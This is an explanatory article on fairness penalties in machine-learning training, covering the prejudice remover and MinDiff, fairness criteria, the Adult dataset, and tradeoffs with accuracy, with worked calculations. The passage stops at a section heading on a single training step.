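# Fairness penalties in training: the prejudice remover, MinDiff and related regularisers

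## What does it mean to build fairness into training?

A fairness penalty is a term that engineers add to the quantity a machine-learning model minimises during training, so that the model treats groups of people more alike. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) introduced an early one, the prejudice remover, in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019) followed with Google's version, MinDiff, in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*.

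Both methods work on binary classifiers, which take a description of a case, such as a loan application, and output a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the case belongs to the class labelled "positive". The user picks a threshold, often 0.5, to turn the score into a yes-or-no decision. The sensitive attribute is the feature, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared. Ordinary training makes no reference to this attribute. It minimises the average error over all the records, which can be low even when one group fares much worse than another.

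### Three criteria and their gaps

Suppose a lender uses such a classifier on 200 applicants and somehow knows which of them would repay. These are made-up figures:

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (100 people) | 54 | 6 | 8 | 32 |
| Group B (100 people) | 30 | 10 | 6 | 54 |

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. The lender approves 62 of the 100 applicants in group A and 36 of the 100 in group B, so the gap is 0.62 − 0.36 = 0.26.

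Equality of opportunity requires one error rate to be the same in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reasoned that people who pay back their loans should have an equal chance of getting one. In group A the lender refuses 6 of the 60 people who would repay, a false negative rate of 0.10. In group B it refuses 10 of 40, which is 0.25. The gap is 0.15. (Their paper states the criterion in terms of true positive rates, but a true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate, so the gap has the same size.)

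Equalized odds also requires the false positive rates to match. The false positive rate is the share of eventual defaulters who get a loan, which is 8 of 40 (0.20) in group A and 6 of 60 (0.10) in group B. Both gaps favour group A, since the lender rejects a smaller share of group A's borrowers who would repay and approves a larger share of its defaulters. A single number for equalized odds has to combine the two gaps, for instance by taking the larger.

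These criteria conflict even when the classifier is perfect. A lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 60 in group A and 40 in group B. With no errors, neither error rate would differ between the groups, but the demographic parity gap would still be 0.20. Hardt and colleagues count this conflict against demographic parity. They also object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match.

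Their argument depends on the labels being correct. Whether someone repaid a loan is a fairly objective fact, but a past manager's rating of someone as "suitable" may reflect prejudice, and equalising error rates measured against prejudiced ratings would carry that prejudice forward. In *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017) associate demographic parity with labels that may be unfair or unreliable, and error-rate criteria with labels assumed to be fair.

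The meaning of "positive" varies between papers in this literature. In the table, positive means approval, so a wrongly refused applicant is a false negative. If positive meant "will default", the same refusal would be a false positive. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, study a Google system that takes adverse action against whatever it classes as positive, so they compare false positive rates. Prost and colleagues do the same for MinDiff. But Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), testing MinDiff in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, compare false negative rates, and remark in a footnote that the choice is arbitrary for their labels (one of their tasks is to tell blond hair from other hair). All three papers call the criterion equality of opportunity, so a reader has to check which error each one equalises, and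 whom that error harms, before comparing their numbers.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

The best-known evidence against simply deleting the sex or race column and training as usual comes from the Adult dataset. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found this dataset in more than three hundred papers on fairness. Adult holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. Each record describes one person by 14 features, including age, education, occupation, race and sex, and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. In 76.07% of the records the person earns $50,000 or less, according to the copy of the documentation in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*.

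Adult is an odd benchmark because few women in the data earn more than its $50,000 cut-off. In 1994 that income stood at the 76th percentile for the whole population but at the 89th for women, so a model can be right about most women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. Ding and colleagues report that a standard logistic regression is 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate on women, whereas in most applications the disadvantaged group gets the worse predictions. When they rebuilt the dataset with the original incomes and moved the cut-off, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Results on Adult therefore probably understate how much accuracy would be lost by enforcing fairness on many other tasks.

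Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer used Adult in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010). Their measure, now the Calders-Verwer score, is the demographic parity gap with its sign kept:

Pr[high income | male] − Pr[high income | female]

Kamishima and colleagues recount the result in their 2012 paper. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the data belong to the high-income class, which gives the labels a score of 0.19. Calders and Verwer trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the features as independent of one another within each class. Its predictions scored 0.34 with sex among the features and 0.28 without it. Deleting sex helped a little, but the predictions remained far more unequal than the data.

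The reason is that other features carry the same information. Without its sex column, the Adult dataset still has a relationship column whose values include "Husband" and "Wife". Less obvious proxies can carry this information too. Suppose that income and the sensitive attribute each equal a common quantity X plus independent noise. A model that predicts income from X alone never uses the attribute, but its predictions still correlate with it, and the correlation is stronger when the noise is smaller. Calders and Verwer called this the red-lining effect, after the practice of drawing red lines on maps around neighbourhoods where many people from minorities lived.

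However, much of the jump from 0.19 to 0.34 comes from naive Bayes. When Kamishima and colleagues trained logistic regression on Adult, the score was 0.189 with sex as an input and 0.184 without it, about the same as in the labels. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015) reports gaps of 18.3 and 17.6 percentage points for logistic regression, and 17.9 both times for a decision tree. Its naive Bayes gaps were smaller than the 19.9 points in the labels, at 13.5 with sex and 10.9 without. But the naive Bayes model with sex predicted a high income for only 15.4% of people, compared with a true share of 24.7%, and fewer positive decisions leave less room for a gap. The largest possible gap is about 23 points at the predicted rate and about 37 at the true rate, so relative to the maximum, the model's predictions were slightly more unequal than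 the labels. Whether a plain classifier amplifies the gap therefore depends on the model and on how the gap is measured. Deleting sex failed more consistently, removing no more than a fifth of the gap in any of these runs.

### Before, during or after training

If deletion does not work, an engineer can intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the data before training. Žliobaitė tried a crude form on the Adult dataset, switching the labels of the lowest-ranked high-income men to "low" and those of an equal number of the highest-ranked low-income women to "high" until the training labels showed no gap. Training on the changed labels reduced logistic regression's gap from 17.6 to 6.9 points and its accuracy from 84.9% to 83.5%.

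Post-processing adjusts a model's outputs without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues give each group its own threshold. The lender in the table, for example, could lower the threshold for group B until it refused 10% of good payers in that group too. This needs no retraining, but the lender must know each applicant's group when deciding. Beutel and colleagues could not use this method because few users had shared their demographic details.

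Fairness penalties are a form of in-processing, which changes the training itself. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) finds that most of the research is on in-processing, with 212 of 341 publications, against 123 on pre-processing and 56 on post-processing (some publications are in more than one group). A penalty can work with group labels for the training examples alone, and Prost and colleagues assume they have labels for only a fraction of those examples. This is a big practical advantage for a company that cannot ask its users for their race or sex every time it makes a decision.

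### The penalised objective

Nearly all the methods in this family share one formula:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

The prediction loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The penalty grows with the disparity between groups. The engineer sets the penalty weight λ before training (Kamishima and colleagues write it as η).

The gap itself works poorly as a penalty because training makes small adjustments that follow a slope, and the gap has no useful slope. A slight change in the model shifts everyone's score a little but usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the gap does not change. Designers therefore penalise a surrogate, a smooth quantity computed from the scores. The prejudice remover uses the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, and MinDiff uses a distance between the two groups' score distributions.

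When λ = 0, the penalty has no effect and training produces the ordinary model. Prost and colleagues' baseline, a small neural network trained on the Adult dataset, was 84.5% accurate and had a gap of 0.12 in false positive rates.

What happens as λ grows follows from a short argument. Let one model minimise the total loss at weight λ₁ and another at a larger weight λ₂, and write L₁, L₂ for their prediction losses and P₁, P₂ for their penalties. Each model is the best at its own weight, so

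L₁ + λ₁P₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁P₂ and L₂ + λ₂P₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂P₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(P₂ − P₁) ≤ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, P₂ cannot exceed P₁, and the first inequality then implies that L₂ is at least L₁. So a heavier weight never raises the penalty and never improves the fit. This holds only if training finds the true minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. It also describes the penalty on the training data, which is different from the gap in decisions about new people.

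### Tradeoff curves and the constant classifier

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so researchers train the model many times with different values of λ and plot each result's accuracy and gap to get the method's tradeoff curve. A model is dominated if another model is at least as good on both accuracy and gap and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable models that no other achievable model dominates.

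The front is a property of the problem, and *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) defines it over every possible classifier. The curve, which people often confuse with the front, shows only what one method found. On the front, a stricter limit on the gap can never raise the best accuracy, as *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints* (2024) points out, because any classifier that meets the strict limit also meets the loose one. But *FairGLVQ* (2024) reports measured curves for two methods on Adult that do not decline steadily as the regularisation gets stronger. Prost and colleagues call their own curves a "Pareto frontier", by which they mean the best points their training runs reached. A weighted sum can miss parts of the real front however finely one varies λ.

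A constant classifier gives everyone the same decision, so anyone can add it to the plot without training anything. If the lender refuses all 200 applicants, both groups have an approval rate of 0, a false negative rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, so every gap is zero. Accuracy is 50%, because half of the applicants would have repaid. On Adult, predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000 is right 76% of the time. A constant score also brings the usual penalties to zero, so a large enough λ can push training towards this useless solution.

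Any model on Adult with an accuracy below about 0.76 is therefore dominated by the constant classifier, however small its gap. This happens in published results. Prost and colleagues tested an older penalty, based on correlation, and found that raising its weight cut the gap in false positive rates from 0.14 to 0.02 while accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The resulting model is 11 points less accurate than the constant classifier and still has a gap. The prejudice remover at η = 30, the heaviest setting that Kamishima and colleagues tabulate for Adult, reached a Calders-Verwer score of 0.010 with an accuracy of 0.769, less than a percentage point above the constant classifier.

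The reference differs from task to task. Among the replacement datasets that Ding and colleagues built, one asks whether a young adult lived at the same address a year earlier. A constant answer is right 73.6% of the time and logistic regression 73.7%, which leaves that model almost no accuracy to trade for fairness. Žliobaitė recommends rescaling accuracy to take account of this, using Cohen's kappa:

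κ = (A − R) / (1 − R)

Here A is the classifier's accuracy and R is the accuracy of random guessing with the same share of positive decisions. Logistic regression's 84.9% on Adult becomes 0.57 on this scale, and the constant classifier's 76% becomes zero.

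## How does the prejudice remover work?

In their 2012 paper, Kamishima and colleagues list three causes of unfair predictions, which they call prejudice, underestimation and negative legacy. The penalty they propose, the prejudice remover, addresses only one form of prejudice.

### Three causes of unfairness

Prejudice here means a statistical dependence on the sensitive attribute, not an attitude. A model has direct prejudice if it uses the attribute itself, so that two people who match on every other feature can get different scores. It has indirect prejudice if its predictions depend statistically on the attribute, whether or not the attribute is an input; the usual example is the red-lining effect. Latent prejudice is a dependence between the attribute and the other features. For example, a lender might record applicants' savings, which are unrelated to race, and their postcodes, which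 reveal it. If the scores depend only on savings, they are independent of race, but the postcodes still contain information about race, and a law or contract could forbid the lender to use that information.

Underestimation occurs when limited data leads a learning algorithm that would be fair with unlimited examples to produce a model more unfair than the data it learned from. The naive Bayes model that Calders and Verwer trained on Adult is a likely case, since its predictions were more unequal than the labels. Kamishima and colleagues remark that convergence with infinite data may not be good enough for society, even if it is good enough for mathematics. Their underestimation index is the Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, between the shares of each combination of class and group in the training data and the same shares in the model's predictions.

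Negative legacy is unfair sampling or labelling in the training data. For example, a bank that has always refused minority applicants without assessing them will have few records of them, while one that has assessed them and wrongly turned them down will have plenty of records with the wrong labels.

The prejudice remover targets indirect prejudice for mostly practical reasons. Deleting the sensitive attribute removes direct prejudice, and few laws require removing latent prejudice. Correcting a negative legacy takes information from outside the training data, such as a small set of fairly labelled cases. Kamishima and colleagues measured underestimation in their experiments but did not try to reduce it. They also treated the labels as correct when measuring accuracy, so a model that corrected a negative legacy would look less accurate.

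### From mutual information to a penalty

Indirect prejudice is a dependence between two variables, and mutual information is a standard way to measure one. It is zero when the variables are independent and grows with how much one reveals about the other. The prejudice index is the mutual information between the predicted class y and the group s:

PI = Σ Pr[y, s] × ln( Pr[y, s] / (Pr[y] × Pr[s]) )

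The sum runs over both classes and every group. Pr[y, s] is the share of people who are in group s and get class y, and Pr[y] × Pr[s] is what that share would be if class and group were unrelated. When the two are equal for every class and group, every logarithm is zero.

During training, the index uses scores, so a person with a score of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a positive and 0.7 of a negative. This makes the index smooth, as a surrogate must be.

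An exact calculation would need the model's output for every possible combination of features, weighted by how common each combination is. With many features that is too much work. Kamishima and colleagues replaced it with averages over the training records. Write pᵢ for the score of person i, m for the mean score of all n people, and mₛ for the mean score in group s. The penalty is then

R = Σᵢ [ pᵢ ln(mₛ / m) + (1 − pᵢ) ln((1 − mₛ) / (1 − m)) ]

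where s is the group that person i belongs to. The logarithms are the same for everyone in a group, so the sum can be collected group by group. With qₛ for the group's share of the records,

R = n × Σₛ qₛ [ mₛ ln(mₛ / m) + (1 − mₛ) ln((1 − mₛ) / (1 − m)) ]

The penalty depends on the scores only through each group's mean. If two groups have the same mean, the penalty is zero however differently their scores are spread. This is one reason a small penalty does not guarantee a small gap in decisions.

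An earlier version needed less computation. In *Fairness-Aware Learning*, Kamishima and Akaho (2011) averaged the features of each group and computed a single score for that imaginary average member. This score can differ from the group's mean score, because logistic regression adds up weighted features to get a number called the log-odds, then converts it to a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. Suppose everyone in group A has log-odds of −1, while half of group B has −4 and the other half has +2. The average member has log-odds of −1 in both groups, so the 2011 penalty is zero, even though the mean score is 0.27 in group A and 0.45 in group B.

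Unlike true mutual information, the shortcut can go below zero, because it combines people's actual scores with logarithms taken from the average members. Training can then lower its loss in ways that have nothing to do with fairness, which may explain the poor results at higher values of η. On Adult, η = 1 looked promising, with an accuracy of 0.843 and a Calders-Verwer score of 0.110. At η = 2 the score rose to 0.444, more than twice its value without a penalty, and at η = 10 it was −0.297, with an accuracy of 0.588. Kamishima and Akaho suspected numerical instability and were still looking for the cause. In 2012 the team wrote that averaging the features had failed to give good approximations.

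The 2011 paper also reports a strange baseline score of −0.031 for logistic regression without the sex column, which would mean that deleting the column almost solved the problem. The 2012 paper reports 0.184 for the same method on the same records, and Žliobaitė got a similar result, so the 2011 figure is probably a mistake.

### A worked example

Take two groups that make up 2/3 and 1/3 of the records, with mean scores of 0.30 and 0.10. These are close to the real figures for men and women in Adult. The overall mean is 0.233. The larger group's bracket in the formula is

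0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.233) + 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.767) = 0.012

and the smaller group's is

0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.233) + 0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.767) = 0.060.

Weighting them by 2/3 and 1/3 gives a prejudice index of about 0.028 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). The index falls quickly if the two means move together while the overall mean stays the same:

| Mean score, larger group | Mean score, smaller group | Difference | Prejudice index |
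|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.0277 |
| 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.10 | 0.0065 |
| 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.0016 |
| 0.233 | 0.233 | 0 | 0 |

For a small difference d between two groups' rates of positive predictions, the prejudice index is roughly q(1 − q)d² / (2m(1 − m)), where q is one group's share of the data and m is the overall rate of positive predictions. Halving the difference therefore cuts the index to about a quarter. The pressure to shrink the difference weakens as the difference gets smaller, so removing the last few percentage points takes a very large penalty weight η.

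A large η can favour a useless model over an accurate one. At η = 30, a difference of 0.20 adds 30 × 0.0277 = 0.83 to the loss per record. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.24, the share of high earners in Adult, has a prediction loss of only 0.55 per record and no penalty. Its total loss is therefore lower than that of any model that keeps a difference of 0.20, however accurate that model is.

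Raw values are hard to compare between datasets, so Kamishima and colleagues also define a normalised prejudice index:

NPI = PI / √( H(Y) × H(S) )

H(Y) and H(S) are the entropies of the predicted class Y and the group S, where entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a variable. PI / H(Y) is the share of the information in the prediction that comes from the group, and PI / H(S) is the share of the information about the group that the prediction reveals. The normalised index is the geometric mean of these two shares. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.047 in the example.

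### The full objective and its local minima

Kamishima and colleagues added their penalty to logistic regression. Each group gets its own set of weights wₛ, and a person with features x in group s gets the score σ(x·wₛ), where σ is the S-shaped curve. Training minimises

−Σᵢ ln(probability the model gives to person i's true class) + η R + (c / 2) Σₛ ‖wₛ‖²

The first term is the prediction loss. The last is an ordinary L2 term, which discourages large weights to prevent overfitting and is unrelated to fairness. Its multiplier c appears as λ in their paper. The final objective as printed there lacks the minus sign at the front, an obvious slip, since minimising it would make the fit as bad as possible. Holistic AI's *Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, a documentation page for a software toolkit, gives the correct sign.

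Using separate weights for each group makes the sensitive attribute an input to the model. Under the paper's definitions, this is direct prejudice, so the method reduces one kind of prejudice while allowing another. Anyone using the model also needs to know each person's group to make a prediction. The penalty, R, doesn't require separate weights. It uses the groups only during training, so an engineer could train one set of weights for everybody.

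Ordinary logistic regression has a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. Adding the penalty destroys this property. In a convex function, the point halfway between two others can never be higher than both, but the penalty violates this rule. If a model's groups have different mean scores, adding a large constant to everyone's log-odds moves all the scores to nearly 1, and subtracting the same constant moves them to nearly 0. The penalty almost vanishes in both cases, but it is larger for the original model, which lies exactly halfway between them.

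With a heavy enough weight on the fairness penalty, the total loss can have several local minima, points where any small change to the parameters increases the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The result of training then depends on the starting point. Kamishima and colleagues started from plain logistic regression, trained separately on each group, and minimised the loss with a standard optimiser, the conjugate gradient method. They admit that it sometimes got stuck.

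### The test on Adult

For their main experiment, Kamishima and colleagues used the 16,281 records in Adult's test file, with sex as the sensitive attribute and thirteen other features. They used five-fold cross-validation: they split the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set.

Kamishima's team compared the prejudice remover mainly with Calders and Verwer's two-naive-Bayes method, which trains one naive Bayes model on the men and another on the women. The method then gradually adjusts the table of class frequencies in each group until the Calders-Verwer score of the model's decisions reaches zero. The original procedure could run forever, so the team altered it slightly.

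| Method | Accuracy | Calders-Verwer score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.850 | 0.184 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 0.826 | 0.267 |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 0.813 | −0.002 |
| Constant classifier | 0.761 | 0 |

The adjusted naive Bayes model is more accurate than the prejudice remover and has a smaller gap at both η = 15 and η = 30. The prejudice remover is more accurate only at η = 5, by 2.9 points, but most of the original gap remains. Naive Bayes also started out less accurate than logistic regression and with a bigger gap, and the adjustment lowered its accuracy by only about one point.

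The rival method has an advantage in the last column because it works directly on the gap in decisions, which that column measures, while the prejudice remover's penalty works on mean scores. But the rival also does better on the team's own measure of efficiency, which divides the prejudice index by the mutual information between predictions and true labels (lower is better). Plain regression without sex as a feature has a ratio of 0.199. The prejudice remover's best ratio is 0.162, at η = 15, but by η = 30 its ratio has risen to 0.394, worse than plain regression. The rival's ratio is 0.00002.

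The model also loses more accuracy for each point of gap removed as η rises. The loss is about 0.2 points between plain regression and η = 5, and about 0.8 between η = 15 and η = 30. At η = 30, the model is barely better than the constant classifier.

The table in Kamishima and colleagues doesn't show how many people each model classed as high earners, but the other columns allow an estimate. For plain regression without sex as a feature, the Calders-Verwer score, the normalised prejudice index (0.049) and the underestimation index (0.039) are all consistent with a model that predicts a high income for about 26% of men and 7% of women. At η = 15, the same three measures (0.050, 0.024 and 0.212) are consistent with about 6% of men and 1% of women. If these estimates are right, the gap between men and women shrank because the model classed hardly anyone as a high earner, and men were still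 about five times as likely as women to be classed as one.

At η = 30, no single pair of rates fits both measures. The Calders-Verwer score is only 0.010, yet the normalised prejudice index is still 0.017, a third of its value without the penalty. Most likely, the five folds produced very different models, some favouring men and others favouring women. Their positive and negative Calders-Verwer scores would cancel in the average, but their prejudice indices would not, because the index is never negative. The score of 0.010 may well understate the typical gap at that setting.

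A crude alternative is to use plain logistic regression and change a random 73% of its positive decisions to negative. This reduces the gap to 0.050, the same as at η = 15, with an accuracy of about 0.79. The penalty's accuracy is only slightly better, at 0.801.

### Does it treat people as individuals?

Kamishima and colleagues concede that the prejudice remover removes prejudice less efficiently than two-naive-Bayes. But they argue that in credit scoring, two-naive-Bayes would raise the scores of everyone in the disadvantaged group equally, even though some are better able to repay than others. The prejudice remover can instead rely more on useful features that are unrelated to the group. They accept that this helps only when members of the group differ in their ability to repay. If they are all much the same, the prejudice remover has to give up accuracy to reduce prejudice, while two-naive-Bayes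 can still remove it.

To back this up they built an artificial dataset of 20,000 people. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1 with equal chance and gets a random number ε from a standard bell curve. Feature a is ε itself. Feature b is ε + 1 in group 1 and ε − 1 in group 0, so it depends on the group. The true class is positive when a + b is zero or more, which holds for 69% of group 1 and 31% of group 0. These are the weights the model learned:

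| | Weight on a | Weight on b | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0, group 0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | −0.03 |
| η = 0, group 1 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 0.06 |
| η = 150, group 0 | 55.3 | −53.0 | −53.6 |
| η = 150, group 1 | 56.1 | −54.1 | 53.6 |

At η = 150 the weight on b is smaller in size than the weight on a, and Kamishima and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty leads the model to ignore features that depend on the group. I​t is hard to agree. The weight on b is only slightly smaller than the weight on a, and it is more than four times as large as it was without the penalty. What changed is its sign. For group 0, putting in b = ε − 1 gives log-odds of

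55.3ε − 53.0(ε − 1) − 53.6 = 2.3ε − 0.6

and the same sum for group 1 gives 2.0ε − 0.5. Both are positive when ε is above roughly 0.25. The model did find a nearly fair rule, with the same cut-off on ε for everyone and about 40% positive decisions in each group. But it got there by using b heavily and letting each group's own constant cancel the shift in it.

The weights also show that training had not finished. In group 1, much smaller weights of 1.5 and 0.5, with a constant of −1.0, produce exactly the same log-odds, 2.0ε − 0.5. Moving gradually from the reported weights towards these would reduce the L2 term without changing anyone's score, so the reported weights are not even a local minimum. Above η = 200 the results became unstable, which the team attributed to the objective's many local minima.

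The dataset cannot support the defence in any case. Within each group, a and b differ by a fixed amount and carry the same information, so any sensible method ranks the group's members in the same order. Supporting the claim about individuals requires data in which removing the group's influence changes that order. The rival shifts everyone in a group by the same amount on the log-odds scale, but the people whose own features already put them near the threshold cross it first, so the method is less blunt than the defence suggests. Unlike the rival, the prejudice remover can re-rank people within a group, but the 2012 experiments do not test whether it re-ranks them well.

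### Later versions and software

The original penalty targets only demographic parity. In tests reported in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), it made the demographic parity gap very small but left a large gap in equalized odds. The penalty also needs a sensitive attribute with only a few possible values.

Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, extend the idea to neural networks, to several attributes at once and to tasks with more than two classes. They estimate the mutual information from each minibatch, the small random sample of records that a network uses for one training step. To get equality of opportunity, they compute it only on records with a positive label. On Adult they combined sex, race and relationship status, each with two values, into eight groups. A weight of about 0.16 was enough to bring every pairwise demographic parity gap within 0.2, but equality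 of opportunity took a weight of about 13. (These weights are not comparable with those of 2012, because the two methods scale their losses differently.)

A tolerance of 0.2 is generous, since plain logistic regression on Adult, with a gap of 0.184 between men and women, would meet it if sex were the only attribute. The penalty also worked less well for equality of opportunity, because negative labels outnumber positive ones by about three to one in Adult and the estimates for the non-white subgroups became unreliable. Every minibatch has to contain enough people from every group, which gets harder as the number of groups grows.

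Most people who try the prejudice remover today will use it through a toolkit such as AIF360, a collection of fairness methods from IBM that runs a modified copy of the 2012 scripts. To train the model, AIF360 writes the data to a temporary file and starts a separate Python process, and it does much the same for each round of predictions. It handles one sensitive attribute at a time and reduces it to two values, privileged or not. If a dataset lists both race and sex as protected and the user picks sex, the code drops race from the inputs. According to comments in the source code, the original scripts fill in missing values crudely, with column averages, and seem to discard any feature listed after the sensitive one.

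The current AIF360 interface lets a user set only η and the names of the sensitive attribute and the label. The default η is 1, a fifth of the smallest weight in the 2012 results, so it will probably have little effect. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for basic facts about twenty fairness methods in their online documentation. For the prejudice remover, they could not find which fairness criterion it enforces or what kinds of sensitive attribute it accepts. Their own information sheet lists it as limited to logistic regression, a two-valued attribute and demographic parity.

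Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.mitigation.PrejudiceRemover* lets the user choose among four starting points for training: all zeros, random values, one plain logistic regression, or a separate one for each group, as in 2012. Because the objective is non-convex, it is worth trying more than one and comparing the results. FairLib's *Prejudice Remover*, a student project, works with any neural network written in PyTorch. Its documentation warns that results can be sensitive to η and that training may need careful tuning.

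The AIF360 and Holistic AI versions of the prejudice remover both need each person's group at prediction time as well as in training, so neither would work for the Google system that Beutel and colleagues studied.

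## How does MinDiff work?

MinDiff grew out of a simpler penalty that Beutel and colleagues built for a Google system for enforcing a product policy. Human raters score a small sample of items from 0 to 1 against the policy. A model learns to predict the average rating, and the system takes adverse action against any item whose predicted rating is above a threshold. A false positive is an item that the system acts against but the raters would have cleared.

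The original model was linear, and its false positive rate for one group of users, called Group 1 in the paper, was 5.3 times the rate for everyone else. Some of the difference arose because Group 1 had more items close to the policy line, where human raters were also unsure. The team therefore also compared items with similar average ratings, which seems to be the basis for the lower ratio of 2.62. Switching to a small neural network, with no fairness penalty, reduced that ratio to 1.44.

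The team then tried adversarial training, in which a second model learns to predict the user's group from the network's last hidden layer while the network learns to prevent accurate predictions. The ratio fell to 1.04, but training was sometimes unstable. With a penalty on the correlation between score and group instead, the ratio was 1.05 and training was more reliable.

A better ratio did not always mean fewer false positives. The penalty for Group 1 hardly helped Group 2, whose ratio went from 1.37 to 1.31. A second penalty, for Group 2, lowered its ratio to 1.11 but not its false positive rate, so the ratio must have improved because everyone else's rate went up.

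### Why zero correlation is not enough

The penalty is |Corr(score, group)|, the size of the correlation regardless of its sign. Only negatively labelled examples enter the correlation, because only they can become false positives. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies two sums of deviations from a mean. Each sum is always zero, so the penalty would be too. The intended quantity is the ordinary correlation, which averages the products of the deviations.)

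With two groups, the correlation reduces to

Corr = √(q(1 − q)) × (m₁ − m₀) / σ

where q is one group's share of the negative examples, m₁ and m₀ are the groups' mean scores, and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores together. It is zero whenever the two means are equal. The prejudice remover has the same blind spot.

Suppose every harmless item in group A scores 0.30, while half of those in group B score 0.05 and the other half 0.55. Both means are 0.30, so the correlation between score and group is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the system takes action against none of group A's harmless items and half of group B's.

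Prost and colleagues wanted a penalty that would also respond to differences like this one. They suggest that the correlation penalty matches the mean and variance of the two groups' scores, but this overstates what it does, since the variances in the example are far apart. They replaced it with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples that Arthur Gretton and colleagues had developed to test whether the samples come from the same distribution.

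Prost and colleagues use "MinDiff" for all penalties that minimise a difference between two slices of data, including the correlation penalty. In most later work, the name refers only to the MMD version.

### The maximum mean discrepancy

MMD starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are. Prost and colleagues tried two:

Gaussian: k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / l²)

Laplace: k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y| / l)

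Both kernels equal 1 for identical scores and fall towards 0 as the scores move apart. The width l controls how quickly they fall. At a distance of l, both are about 0.37.

For m scores x from one group and n scores y from the other, the penalty is

MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The first and last terms are the average similarity within each group. The middle term subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the groups have the same scores in the same proportions, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

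This example compares the scores {0.2, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.8} using the Gaussian kernel exp(−12.5d²), where d is the distance between two scores and l is about 0.28. The kernel equals 1 when a score is compared with itself, and 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011 at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

- Within each group: (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607) / 4 = 0.803
- Between the groups: (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135) / 4 = 0.222
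- MMD² = 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 = 1.16

The largest possible value is 2, when each group has a single score and the two scores are very far apart relative to l. The same kernel gives 0.61 for the earlier example, in which the means were equal and the correlation was zero.

Prost and colleagues call this quantity MMD, without the square. *Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)*, in the documentation of the statistics package elicito, labels the same formula the biased, squared MMD. The bias comes from comparing each score with itself. If two batches of 32 scores came from the same distribution, with a typical similarity of 0.5 between scores, their average MMD² would be about 0.03 rather than zero.

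Computed over whole distributions, MMD with either kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the two groups' negative examples have identical score distributions, their false positive rates are equal at every threshold. Equality of opportunity requires equal rates only at the threshold in use, so an MMD of zero is a stricter condition. A small but nonzero MMD guarantees less, partly because moving all the scores closer together also lowers it.

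### What the kernel width changes

The table shows MMD² with a Gaussian kernel at four widths. The first pair of groups is {0.2, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.8}. The second is {0.3, 0.3} and {0.05, 0.55}, which have the same mean.

| Kernel width l | Means differ | Means equal, spreads differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 0.28 | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0032 | 0.000001 |

With a very wide kernel, MMD² is approximately 2(m₁ − m₀)² / l². It then depends almost entirely on the means, so MMD has the same weakness as correlation.

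A very narrow kernel, by contrast, treats any two distinct scores as unrelated. Moving them a little closer together barely changes the penalty, so the penalty gives training almost no gradient.

Even a moderate width can move some scores the wrong way when the groups are far apart. In the worked example, a small step down the slope raises the 0.4 and lowers the 0.6, as intended, but it also lowers the 0.2 and raises the 0.8, moving them away from the other group. This happens because MMD falls when a group's own scores spread out, as well as when the two groups become more alike, and at this width the effect of spreading out is stronger for the outer scores. With l = 1, all four scores move towards the other group. The problem should be milder in practice, since real groups usually overlap and a network cannot move each score independently.

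### One training step

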